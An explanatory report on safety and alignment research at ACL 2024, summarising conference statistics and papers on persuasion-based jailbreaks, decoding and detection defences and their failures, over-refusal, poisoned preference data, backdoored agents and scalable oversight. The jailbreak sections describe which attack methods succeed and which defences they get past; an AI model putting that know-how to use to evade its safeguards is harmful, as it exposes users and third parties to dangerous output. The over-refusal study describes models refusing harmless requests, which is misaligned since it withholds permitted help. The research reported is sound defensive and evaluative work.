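# Safety and alignment research on large language models at ACL 2024 in Bangkok

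## What was ACL 2024, and how much of it was about safety?

ACL 2024 was the 62nd annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the scholarly society for research on computers and human language, also called natural language processing (NLP). It took place in Bangkok from 11 to 16 August 2024, with one day of tutorials, three days of talks and posters, and two days of workshops. The annual meeting is the flagship of the several conferences the association runs each year.

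The society was founded in 1962 as the Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics and took its present name in 1968. Its 1979 meeting published 23 papers, according to the welcome message in the 2024 proceedings by Claire Gardent of the French research agency CNRS, that year's general chair (ACL, 2024). The 2024 meeting accepted 940 for its main programme alone. Over those decades the field moved from symbolic rules to statistics and then to neural networks, and by 2024 the most important of these networks were large language models. All three keynote talks in Bangkok were about them.

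### Terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions. This further training includes safety tuning, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful output.

Alignment is the broader term. It means making a model's behaviour match what people want, which includes helpfulness, tone and accuracy as well as refusals. In older language research, the word instead means matching the words of a sentence to the words of its translation, or the entries of one database to those of another. Papers in Bangkok used both senses, which makes it harder to count those about model behaviour.

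Preference training is a common way to align language models. People, or another model, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train a second model to predict which answer people would pick, then use its predictions as scores to train the first model to give higher-scoring answers.

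A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-tuned model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Researchers measure jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another model. Two judges can score the same answers differently, so rates from different papers often can't be compared. The opposite failure is over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

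The special theme of ACL 2024 was open science, open data and open models. Central to the theme were open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not their data and code are public.

### How papers got in

Every paper went through two stages. Authors first sent it to ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a reviewing service shared by the association's conferences. At least three reviewers assessed it, and an area chair wrote a summary judgement called a meta-review. The authors then decided whether to "commit" the paper to ACL 2024. If they did, senior area chairs recommended acceptance or rejection, and the three program chairs made the final decision. According to Gardent, 2024 was the first year in which all the association's conferences relied entirely on ARR. Most of the papers came from ARR's February 2024 cycle, which had 4,209 reviewers and 718 area chairs. ACL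 recruited 72 senior area chairs of its own.

Authors can drop out between the stages, so there is no obvious number of submissions to divide by. The program chairs started with the 4,835 papers from the February cycle. Authors withdrew 276 before the reviews came out, and the organisers rejected 169 without review, which left 4,390. The chairs counted the 4,244 of these that named ACL as a preferred venue or named no venue. They added three that had named another conference but came to ACL anyway, and 160 from other ARR cycles, for a total of 4,407.

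4,244 + 3 + 160 = 4,407

The chairs accepted 940 of 4,407 submissions (21.3%) to the main conference and another 975 (22.1%) to *Findings of the ACL*, a companion publication for sound work that does not make the main proceedings. Findings papers had their own poster sessions in Bangkok.

The 21.3% figure understates the acceptance rate at the last stage, because authors committed only 2,931 of the 4,407 papers. Of those, the main conference accepted 32.1%, and the two tiers together accepted 65.3%. Presumably many of the other 1,476 papers had received discouraging reviews, and their authors revised them or submitted them elsewhere. So 21.3% is probably the better guide to a paper's chances at submission, and 32.1% to its chances once its authors had read the reviews and decided to go on.

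ACL's *Call for Main Conference Papers* set 15 February 2024 as the submission deadline, 15 May for decisions and 5 June for final versions. The papers presented in August therefore mostly describe experiments on models from 2023 or the first weeks of 2024. A recent policy change also let authors post preprints during review, so a paper describing an attack could be public for months before it was presented in Bangkok.

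### How the awards worked

Reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs nominated 102 papers for awards. A committee of 20 members and three chairs, Hal Daumé, Raquel Fernández and Yuji Matsumoto, read the nominated papers and chose the winners. It could name up to 0.25% of accepted papers as best papers and up to 2.5% as outstanding papers, and it gave special awards for social impact and for the best resource (typically a dataset or a tool). Submissions that had stayed anonymous to the public throughout review competed for separate best and outstanding paper awards, which were meant to offset the new freedom to post preprints.

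The senior area chairs of each track picked papers from their own track for awards, and the program chairs picked one best paper from the theme track. Neither choice went through the committee.

The program chairs chose 102 papers for talks, separately from the nominations, which also numbered 102. They wanted the programme to cover a diverse set of topics, so a talk at ACL 2024 is weaker evidence of a paper's standing than an award is.

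### Where safety sat in the programme

The call for papers listed 24 subject areas, none of them for safety or alignment. The nearest were "Ethics, Bias, and Fairness" and "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP". Summarization, lexical semantics, and sentence-level semantics each had their own area, and phonology shared one with morphology and word segmentation. The list was explicitly open-ended, so authors could submit a jailbreak paper, but they had to choose another area for it. Generation, machine learning, and resources and evaluation would all have been reasonable choices.

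Because safety had no track of its own, senior area chairs of broader tracks recommended which safety papers to accept, and there was no track award for safety. There is also no official total for safety submissions, so it is impossible to calculate from the published figures whether safety papers were accepted at a higher or lower rate than the 21.3% average.

The ethics committee examined papers flagged for ethical problems, and Gardent wrote that its chairs, Aurélie Névéol and Alice Oh, had to handle many more than expected. Some of these may have been safety papers, since a paper that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards could easily be flagged. But ACL gave neither a number nor a breakdown, and ethical flags can also concern how researchers gathered data or treated annotators, so the committee's workload is at most weak evidence of how much safety research was submitted.

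The keynotes touched on reliability more than safety. Sunita Sarawagi of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay asked whether showing a model a few examples in its prompt is the best way to adapt it to a new task, considering accuracy, robustness and efficiency together. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University asked whether LLMs can reason and plan. He argued that the models of the day could answer almost any question, but with no guarantee of being right, and proposed pairing them with separate programs that check their output. Barbara Plank of LMU Munich, who came closest to the subject of trust, argued in her abstract that the rise of LLMs had made NLP research more homogeneous, and that the field should accept more variation in the inputs it tests, the outputs it allows and the research it does. None of the three abstracts mentions misuse, jailbreaks or safety tuning.

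The workshops show the same pattern. ACL's *Workshops* page lists 32, and none has safety or alignment in its name. Five come near:

- The Fifth Workshop on Privacy in NLP.
- The Human-Centered Large Language Modeling Workshop, whose organisers included Diyi Yang of Stanford, also a co-author of the conference's award-winning paper on persuasion as a jailbreak.
- The Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing.
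- Cross-Cultural Considerations in NLP.
- The Workshop on Data Contamination, which is the problem of test questions leaking into training data, so that a model's score reflects memory more than skill.

The rest ranged from argument mining and ancient languages to molecules and climate change.

The gap should not be given too much weight, because the workshop and tutorial chairs made their selection jointly with three sister conferences held the same year, and a subject missing from Bangkok could have its meeting elsewhere. TrustNLP, the workshop on trustworthy NLP, met in Mexico City in June, alongside the association's North American conference. The tutorials in Bangkok gave the subject more room than the workshops did. Of only six, one covered the vulnerability of large language models to adversarial attacks, and another covered watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's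 text so that a detector can recognise it later.

### Counting the titles

There is no track to count, so titles are the best available measure. The figures here cover the first 824 titles in the long-paper volume, ACL's *Proceedings of the 62nd Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2024). They exclude short papers and Findings.

The strictest rule, counting only titles that contain "safe", "safety" or "jailbreak", including names such as *SafeDecoding*, gives 10. A slightly looser rule also counts titles that use none of those words but plainly concern over-refusal, attacks on safety tuning or preference training, or defences against such attacks. This adds 4: one on over-refusal, one on defending against "alignment-breaking" attacks, one on attacking the guard models that screen an LLM's output, and one on poisoning the human feedback used in preference training.

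| What the title concerns | Titles | Share of 824 |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "safe", "safety" or "jailbreak" | 10 | 1.2% |
| Safety tuning, attacks or over-refusal, in other words | 4 | 0.5% |
| Aligning models, or learning from human feedback | 24 | 2.9% |
| Hallucination (a model stating falsehoods as fact) | 14 | 1.7% |
| Detecting or watermarking machine-written text | 17 | 2.1% |

The rows for hallucination and for aligning models share one paper, on using a model's own judgements to make it more factual.

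The third row needs the most care. About 40 of the 824 titles contain some form of the word "align", and 13 of those use it in an unrelated sense: word alignment between languages, entity alignment between databases, or the alignment of images with text. A keyword search would have included them all. Many of the 24 that do concern model behaviour have little to do with preventing harm. One aligns models for controllable product recommendations, another adapts a model to Chinese medicine, and a third improves a compressed model's conversation. These papers use the same training methods as safety work, and some of their results carry over to it, but calling them safety research would stretch the term.

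The 2024 count can reasonably be put at anywhere from 14 titles (1.7%) for safety in the narrow sense to 38 (4.6%) for safety and alignment together. The narrow count also depends on judgment. A stricter definition might exclude the over-refusal paper. Adding *BadAgent* (on planting hidden triggers in LLM agents), *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* and *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* would bring the count to 17 (2.1%), and no reasonable definition of narrow safety would put it much higher.

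Counting by title gives too low a figure, because a paper can measure harmful output in one experiment without mentioning it in the title. Work on how models express uncertainty is also relevant to safety, though not part of the field. About ten papers on social bias, stereotypes and fairness belong to the older ethics tradition, which the call for papers did recognise. Counting bias, hallucination, privacy and the detection of machine-written text as "trustworthiness" would give a much larger share of the programme, perhaps twice the 4.6%.

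At least 25 of the same titles concern translation between languages, the subject that came first in the association's name in 1962. That is well over one and a half times the number on safety in the narrow sense. Hallucination had as many papers as safety, and text detection and watermarking together had slightly more. Judging by the titles, the field's main worry about LLMs in early 2024 was that they would get things wrong or pass for human writers, followed closely by the worry that they would help with something dangerous.

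Of the 14 papers, six present attacks and five present ways to detect, block or undo them. Two test the safety of larger systems, one in which a model uses external tools and one in which several models work together. The last is the paper on over-refusal. Almost all of this work is about whether a model will comply with a bad request. None of the 14 titles mentions a model that deceives its developers or pursues its own aims, subjects that safety researchers outside natural language processing were already discussing at length.

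### The dispute over what belongs at ACL

Members of the association disagreed publicly about what the conference is for, which partly determines whether safety research should have a larger place there. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and the association's president in 2024, argued in her address that ACL is not an AI conference. Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University, one of the organisers of the data contamination workshop, published a reply disagreeing with her.

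The programme has evidence for both sides. The 24 areas in the call were overwhelmingly areas of language research, and the list did not use the term "artificial intelligence". But the accepted papers included work on language models for proteins, agents that browse the web, benchmarks of olympiad mathematics and methods for compressing neural networks. In many of these, language is mainly the medium through which a general-purpose system works. Some contributors had other concerns about the field's direction. Will Aitken and colleagues set out to quantify how far NLP relies on industry's artifacts and contributions, and Steven Bird asked in the title of his paper whether NLP must be "extractive".

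Safety papers fall on both sides of this line. A paper on altering a model's parameters to restore its refusals is machine learning and could have gone to any general AI conference. But persuasion is an old subject in dialogue research. The volume that contains the persuasion jailbreak paper also has one on building a persuasive language model and another on whether LLMs can detect intentions in persuasive conversations, and neither title mentions safety. A narrower ACL would still have had good reason to accept the jailbreak paper, because it studies how the wording of a request changes the answer, but less reason to accept the parameter-editing paper.

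## What did the papers on jailbreaks and defences find?

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) won the conference's Best Social Impact Paper Award for *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*. They claim that the ordinary techniques people use to persuade each other also work on language models, and that this makes everyday conversation a safety risk. The defence papers at the conference mostly dealt with other kinds of attack.

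### Persuasion as a jailbreak

Earlier jailbreak research mostly treated the model as a program to break. One well-known attack, GCG, uses a model's internal calculations to find a string of near-gibberish that makes it comply with a harmful request. Other attacks present the request as part of an elaborate role-play. Zeng and colleagues argued that this work overlooked users with no technical skill, who might plead, flatter or cite an authority.

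"How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them" lists 40 persuasion techniques drawn from psychology, communication research, sociology and marketing. They range from logical appeals and expert endorsement to time pressure and threats. The paper classes nine as unethical, including false promises and spreading rumours. The researchers then trained a version of GPT-3.5 to rewrite any harmful request using a named technique.

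The first experiment tested all 40 techniques on GPT-3.5 with 33,600 rewritten prompts, based on three harmful requests for each of 14 risk categories drawn from OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-3.5 blocked the plain requests, but persuasion worked to some extent in every category. It worked most often for requests about fraud and illegal activity, and less often for those about hate, harassment and violence. Logical appeals and appeals to authority were among the most effective techniques, while threats worked poorly. The best technique also varied by category, so blocking a few techniques would not solve the problem.

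The second experiment, which produced the headline results, used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and a rewriting model retrained on 230 prompts that had already worked. GPT-4 rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a jailbreak. Each trial went through the 40 techniques in turn until one worked. Within ten trials, the attack succeeded on 92% of requests for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 94% for GPT-3.5 and 92% for GPT-4.

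The 92% success rate is for a persistent attacker with an automatic rewriter, not for a single persuasive message. Ten trials allow up to 400 prompts per request, and only one has to succeed. If every prompt had the same independent chance of working, a chance of about 0.6% would be enough to produce a 92% success rate. The real chances were mostly higher, because three trials (at most 120 prompts) already succeeded on 68% of requests for Llama-2, 86% for GPT-3.5 and 88% for GPT-4.

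Repetition also gives the judge up to 400 chances to make a mistake, but this probably did not inflate the result much. Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2 scored 0% after three trials, so about 6,000 prompts per model produced no top rating. This is only partial reassurance, because flat refusals are easy to judge. The researchers suggested that Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training might explain Claude's resistance, but they didn't test this. The other attacks they tried also succeeded on at most 4% of requests to Claude, so its resistance was not specific to persuasion.

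Two of the paper's broader claims seem weaker than its main result. One is that more capable models may be easier to persuade. After three trials, the attack had succeeded on one more request out of 50 with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, but after ten trials it had succeeded on one fewer. The other is the emphasis on everyday users, since the experiments relied on a specially trained rewriting model. The researchers considered a widespread attack relatively unlikely because most people would find it hard to produce such prompts at scale. They informed Meta and OpenAI before publication and withheld the rewriting model.

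Yu Fu and colleagues, in a paper listed in the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), argued that safety tuning protects some language tasks less well than others. Their example was summarization, which they treated as a possible route for attacks. If they are right, a model that passes a safety test made of direct questions may still fail when given the same material as a document to process.

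### Defences that change the answer

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and picks from the likeliest. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, noticed that when a jailbreak succeeds, words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", are usually still near the top of the list. They are just less likely than "Sure". The defence raises their probability in three steps:

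1. Developers make a copy of the model and train it on the model's own refusals of 36 harmful requests. This copy is the "expert".
2. For each of the first two tokens of an answer, both models read the prompt, and the method keeps only tokens that rank highly in both.
3. The method combines the two probabilities for each remaining token, rescales the results to add up to 1, and picks a token. From the third token on, the original model continues alone.

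The formula for the combination is

P(x) = p(x) + α × (q(x) − p(x))

where p(x) is the original model's probability for token x, q(x) is the expert's, and α sets the strength of the correction. The main experiments used α = 3.

This example uses invented numbers and only two candidate tokens. Under a jailbreak, the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.60 and "Sorry" 0.40, while the expert model gives "Sure" 0.45 and "Sorry" 0.55.

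"Sure": 0.60 + 3 × (0.45 − 0.60) = 0.15

"Sorry": 0.40 + 3 × (0.55 − 0.40) = 0.85

The answer now begins with "Sorry", even though the expert only slightly preferred it. With a larger disagreement, the value for "Sure" would fall below zero, and a method that picks the highest value would never choose it. On a harmless request, the two models should mostly agree, so the correction is close to zero.

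On Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety tuning, six jailbreak methods had success rates between 40% and 100%. The defence SafeDecoding cut these to between 0% and 9%. Llama-2-7B-Chat was harder to attack, with a highest success rate of 32% without the defence and no more than 4% with it. SafeDecoding slightly lowered scores on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general helpfulness, from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama-2. Generating each token took 7% and 3% longer, respectively.

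These success rates came from a judge that looks for stock refusal phrases. Xu and colleagues reported that in 31 of 250 responses the model first refused and then complied, which such a judge could count as a refusal. They also had GPT-4 rate how harmful the answers were. On Vicuna, the average score under each attack fell from at least 3.6 out of 5 to below 1.5, so most of the improvement looks real.

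In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) attribute jailbreaks to ordinary training, which aims to make models both helpful and safe but does not settle which goal comes first when the two conflict. Their simpler defence adds text to the prompt that tells the model to put safety first, shows it one harmless request with an answer and one harmful request with a refusal, and asks it to write a short analysis before replying. Developers can hide the analysis from users.

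The test combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions, and a trained classifier judged the answers. Average attack success fell from 66.4% to 3.6% on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and from 48.3% to 3.1% on GPT-4. The defence was less effective on the smaller open models, where attack success fell from 57.8% to 35.0% on Vicuna-7B and from 68.2% to 19.2% on Vicuna-33B. The researchers' explanation, which seems plausible, is that stronger models follow instructions better, both the defender's and the attacker's.

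The protection also reduced answer quality more in the smaller models. On one set of 80 harmless questions, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Vicuna-7B's win rate fell from 72.5% to 50.0%, and ChatGPT's from 96.3% to 87.5%. On a second set of 100 questions, ChatGPT lost only one point.

A second version builds the priority into training. Each harmful request appears twice, once with a "safety first" instruction and a refusal, and once with a "helpfulness first" instruction and a harmful answer. Using both is meant to stop the model from ignoring the instruction, as it could if every example had the same one. Attack success on Llama-2-13B was 6.6%, compared with 71.0% after training on harmless requests alone and 20.3% after training that also included ordinary refusals. Helpfulness barely changed. Leaving out the harmful answers raised attack success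 only to 8.0%, and including them teaches the model to answer harmful requests when told to. Their small benefit doesn't seem worth that risk for any model whose instructions an outsider can change.

### Defences that check the request

Two other papers presented ways to detect harmful requests before the model answers them. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients, which developers normally compute during training. A gradient shows how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect its error on a given example. GradSafe pairs the user's prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient without updating the model.

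GradSafe detects harmful prompts using groups of parameters on which harmful prompts produce gradients that point in similar directions and harmless prompts do not. The researchers called these parameters safety-critical, and found them in Llama-2-7B-Chat using only two harmful and two harmless prompts. GradSafe measures how closely a new prompt's gradients on these parameters match the harmful pattern, and flags the prompt if the average similarity passes a threshold.

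GradSafe detects unsafe prompts, so Xie and colleagues reported detection scores rather than attack success rates before and after its use. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, it caught 67% of the unsafe ones, and its precision, the share of flagged prompts that were unsafe, was 75%. Llama Guard, a detector that Meta trained on about 10,000 examples, caught 40% with similar precision. On XSTest, which mixes 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that resemble them, GradSafe caught 95% of the unsafe prompts. Its precision there implies that it also flagged about 32 of the safe prompts, or 13%, and refusing those would make a model less helpful.

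The detection method depends on the model's existing safety tuning. Its summary score on XSTest (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.936 to 0.574 with the version of Llama-2 that had no safety tuning. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, so outsiders could not apply it to GPT-4.

*Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence that needs only the model's replies. If the model refuses a request, the refusal stands. Otherwise, the system makes 20 copies of the request, deletes a random 30% of the tokens from each, and checks how the model begins its reply to each copy. If more than a fifth of the replies begin with a refusal, the system rejects the original request.

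The idea is that deleting parts of an attack string often breaks it, leaving a damaged but recognisably harmful question. A harmless question usually still looks harmless after deletions. The threshold is above zero because deletions can make a harmless question unintelligible, and the model may then say it can't answer.

Cao and colleagues' defence cut the success rate of GCG strings optimised for each request from 98.7% to 10.7% on Vicuna-7B and from 96.0% to 6.7% on Guanaco-7B, both open models. On GPT-3.5, it cut the success rate of popular handwritten jailbreaks from 82.0% to 8.0%. The share of harmless requests answered stayed at 99.3% on GPT-3.5 and fell from 95.3% to 92.0% on Guanaco. They report that the defence adds less than 20% extra time.

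### When models refuse too much

Most of these helpfulness tests used ordinary requests, so they could easily miss over-refusal. In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a test of 300 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program). Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 45.7% of them, GPT-4 15.3% and Mistral-7B 7.3%.

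To find the cause, they measured how much individual words affected a model's judgement of whether a sentence was safe. "Kill" had about as much influence in a harmless sentence as in a harmful one. The models apparently reacted to the word and gave too little weight to the rest of the sentence. A system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that stressed safety made this worse.

Their remedy, Self-Contrastive Decoding, is close to SafeDecoding in reverse. It runs the model with and without the safety prompt, treats the difference between the two outputs as the push toward refusal, and subtracts 2.5 times that difference. This cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusal rate on the safe half of XSTest from 54.4% to 10.0%, while just removing the safety prompt cut it only to 38.0%.

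Shi and colleagues found almost no loss of safety when they compared answers to openly harmful questions, even though subtracting the difference more than once pushes the model past the point it would reach with no safety prompt. But those were plain questions, and a jailbreak is designed to exploit the kind of reduced caution that this method creates. *SafeDecoding* and *OverKill* each fixed one problem with a correction that does not depend on what the user asks. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) criticises both for this, arguing that a method that always adds a push toward refusal, or always subtracts one, cannot both reduce over-refusal and keep the model safe.

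### How the defences held up

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail once attackers know about it. The four defence papers did little to test this. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that people might design attacks against their method, as did Xie and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues wrote four prompts meant to undo their safety-first instruction, which raised the average attack success rate on ChatGPT from 3.6% to 7.8%, and from 5.0% to 16.4% for one type of role-play attack. Cao and colleagues tried three ways around their defence, and none worked. These results are mildly encouraging, but researchers have little incentive to break their own method, and four handwritten prompts are a weak test.

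In the persuasion paper, Zeng and colleagues ran their ten-trial attack against several published defences, including Cao and colleagues' random deletion, and against some of their own. This is a better test of random deletion because Zeng and colleagues had no stake in that defence.

| Defence | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4's MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
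| Random deletion | 82% | 84% | 80% | not reported |
| Rephrasing the prompt | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| System prompt: "not easily persuaded" | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Summarizer trained on persuasive prompts | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

Random deletion, which had cut the success rates of other attacks by 70 to 90 percentage points, cut the persuasion attack's by 10 to 12. This is probably because a persuasive paragraph doesn't depend on exact wording, so its argument is still clear with 30% of the words missing. Cao and colleagues also proved that their defence works under certain conditions, but the proof assumes that the attacker inserts text into a harmful question. It doesn't cover persuasion, which rewrites the question itself.

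The summarizer reduces a prompt to its core request, so the model can detect and refuse a harmful one. It was by far the strongest defence in the table, but it lowered GPT-4's helpfulness score by more than two points. Adding one sentence to the system prompt barely reduced helpfulness and more than halved the attack's success rate on all three models. The added sentence seems the better choice for most uses, though 38% of the requests still succeed against GPT-4.

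*A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024; a different team from that of *SafeDecoding*) made a broader comparison, also with discouraging results. It tested nine attacks and seven defences on Vicuna, Llama-2 and GPT-3.5. Fixed templates generally worked better than attacks that use a model's internals. Only one defence did well: Bergeron, in which a second language model helps the first to spot dangerous content. The other six, including Robustly Aligned LLM, either let attacks through or blocked too many harmless prompts. Robustly Aligned LLM was also significantly slow in these tests, although its developers reported less than 20% extra time.

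The same study found that GPT-4 labelled harmful answers with 87.4% accuracy, compared with 92% for a small classifier trained for the job. Many figures in this literature, including the persuasion result, come from using GPT-4 as the judge. Zeng and colleagues used a more detailed scoring guide, and earlier work had found that scores based on it agreed well with human ratings, so their error rate may well be lower.

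Results like these go out of date quickly. Zhang and colleagues ran their 1,000 test prompts on two versions of GPT-4 with no added defence. The attacks succeeded 48.3% of the time on the June 2023 version and 11.9% on the January 2024 version. Zeng and colleagues used the June 2023 version, so their 92% success rate could be much lower on later models. But Zhang's prompts did not come from Zeng's persuasion method, and a model can get better at resisting familiar templates without getting better at resisting new arguments. Because the effect on later models is uncertain, the 92% is best read as a finding about models from 2023.

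Newer models have not closed the gap in general. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 models with 56 jailbreak techniques. A further kind of attack, which interferes with how a model's response begins, multiplied the success rate by 3.4 on average. On one model, Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, the rate rose from 0.6% to 96.5%. The study did not report a test of SafeDecoding, but that defence seems especially exposed to this kind of attack because it acts only on the first two tokens of an answer. All four defences also depend on the attacker being unable to alter the system, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can alter it.

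## What did the papers on alignment and trustworthiness find?

Jailbreak researchers take a model's intended behaviour as given and test whether it survives an attack. Other papers in Bangkok examined whose idea of good behaviour a model learns in the first place.

### Whose preferences can a model follow?

Preference training usually gives each answer a single score. Because people disagree, that score ends up close to an average rater's view. If two of three users like long answers and the third wants short ones, the model learns to write long answers for all three. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed directional preference alignment, a method that keeps several scores separate and lets each user decide how much each one counts.

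Their experiments used two scores from 0 to 100, one for helpfulness and one for verbosity (wordiness). The user supplies two weights, v₁ and v₂, and training pushes the model toward answers with the highest weighted sum:

R = v₁ × helpfulness + v₂ × verbosity

The squares of the weights must add up to 1, so the pair represents a direction and sets only the balance between the two goals. A negative v₂ means that shorter responses are preferred.

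One setting in the paper uses the weights (0.8, −0.6). In an invented example with these weights, the longer of two answers scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and the shorter one scores 60 and 35.

Longer answer: 0.8 × 70 − 0.6 × 60 = 20

Shorter answer: 0.8 × 60 − 0.6 × 35 = 27

The shorter answer scores higher for this user, but for a user who cares only about helpfulness, with weights (1, 0), the longer one scores higher, 70 to 60.

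To teach a model to respond to the weights, Wang and colleagues first trained a scoring model on answers that people or GPT-4 had rated. For each prompt they then drew five directions at random, generated 16 answers for each direction, and kept the one with the highest R. They trained the language model on the answers they kept, with the weights written into the system prompt, and ran the process four times. A user can then adjust the model's answers just by changing the numbers in the prompt. An earlier method, SteerLM, let users request exact scores, such as 10 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity, but there may be no answer to a given question with those scores. Using a direction avoids this problem because one of the available answers will always score highest for it.

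The team tested the method on Mistral-7B. It achieved a better trade-off between helpfulness and verbosity than SteerLM or direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard form of preference training, when rated by the team's own scoring model. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge on 805 prompts, it still beat SteerLM but only roughly matched DPO. The second comparison is more credible because the scoring model used in the first had also guided the training.

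People also easily disagree about length. If harmlessness were one of the scores, a user could give it a low or negative weight, so developers would have to set a minimum weight and would again be choosing for everyone.

Developers who use separate scores must still decide what each score should mean. In *Whose Preferences?* (2024), Lerner and colleagues asked crowdworkers how a content moderator should treat one sentence compared with another. The answers varied with the raters' age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity, even when the raters were estimating what the average American would think. Models trained on different groups' answers differed in accuracy on the same test set. A majority vote among these models improved accuracy for several overlapping groups. But a user who gives more weight to "fairness" still gets the raters' version of it. Raters may also act in bad faith, and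 *RLHFPoison*, another paper in the proceedings, is about how corrupted preference data can steer training.

### Can people supervise work that is too hard for them to label?

Preference training also assumes that raters can recognise a good answer. On some specialised physics questions, even people with or studying for a PhD get as many as 40% wrong. Supervising a model on work that people can't reliably judge is a problem safety researchers call "scalable oversight". In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained only on easy questions, which people can label correctly, also does well on hard ones.

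They divided each of four existing question sets into easy and hard questions using human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. They gave the hard questions to Llama-2-70B under three conditions: with no examples, easy examples or hard examples. In the main tests, the only training was eight or ten solved questions in the prompt. Other tests used 160 questions to adjust the model's parameters or to train a small classifier on top of it.

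Their measure is the share of the performance gap that easy examples recover:

share recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each term is the model's accuracy on hard questions. In a hypothetical case, the model gets 50% right with no examples, 58% with easy examples and 60% with hard examples.

(58 − 50) / (60 − 50) = 0.8

Easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap. The actual results were:

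| Hard test questions | How the team measured difficulty | Share recovered | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Grade level | 96% | ±10 |
| School science | Difficulty rating | 98% | ±36 |
| School science | Thinking skills required | 100% | ±20 |
| College science and maths | High school or college | 97% | ±59 |
| General knowledge | Reasoning steps | 72% | ±93 |
| Maths word problems | Reasoning steps | 79% | ±60 |

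These margins make the headline range of 70% to 100% look less certain. The school science results are solid, but the evidence on harder material is only suggestive. Although Hase and colleagues describe the results as statistically significant, the p-values for the college and general-knowledge questions were both about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. This is partly because they had few hard questions to test on, between 333 and 603 outside school science.

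The effect also weakened as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On the college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%. If hard questions cost twice as much to label, though, spending the same money on easy ones gave better results more often than not. Easy data also gave better results when 10% of its labels were wrong, if the error rate for hard data was 20%.

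Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge the model already has rather than teach it new skills. This seems right, since ten examples could hardly teach college physics. The team concluded that scalable oversight may be easier than researchers had thought. The result supports this for one part of the problem, getting a model to use what it knows. But people had already verified the answer to every hard question in the study, and the team couldn't rule out that the model had seen some of the test questions during its original training. Tests with a fixed answer key also can't reproduce the more worrying case for oversight, in which a wrong answer looks right to the rater and training rewards the mistake.

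### Can users tell when a model is unsure?

People who can't check an answer may judge it by how confident it sounds. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied whether this is a good idea. They asked nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 versions of the instructions, for 125,244 queries in total. They then searched the answers for phrases that express certainty ("I'm confident") or doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe").

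The models almost never stated their confidence without being asked. The paper reports that 5% of answers included such a phrase in one place and 0% in another. Instructions to express confidence raised the share to 65%. Across all the added instructions, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. The wording gave some indication of accuracy, but even the confident answers were right only 53% of the time, compared with 32% for the doubtful ones and 25% for random guessing.

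The team also ran experiments with people. In the first, 25 participants saw questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI assistant's reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident or plain, such as "The answer is". When the opening expressed doubt, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time. Since models mostly answer in plain statements, users will tend to take most answers as certain.

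In a second experiment, three new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds for points and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. For one group, the assistant's confidence always matched its accuracy, and these players chose correctly 97% of the time. For another, five of the first 20 answers were confidently wrong. Those players scored 76% while the wording was unreliable and only 86% afterwards, when it was reliable. A third group, whose assistant was needlessly doubtful in five early answers, fell to 66% but recovered to 98%. Overconfidence seems to do more lasting damage than excessive caution. The groups were small, all the participants lived in the United States, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude people who weren't trying, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

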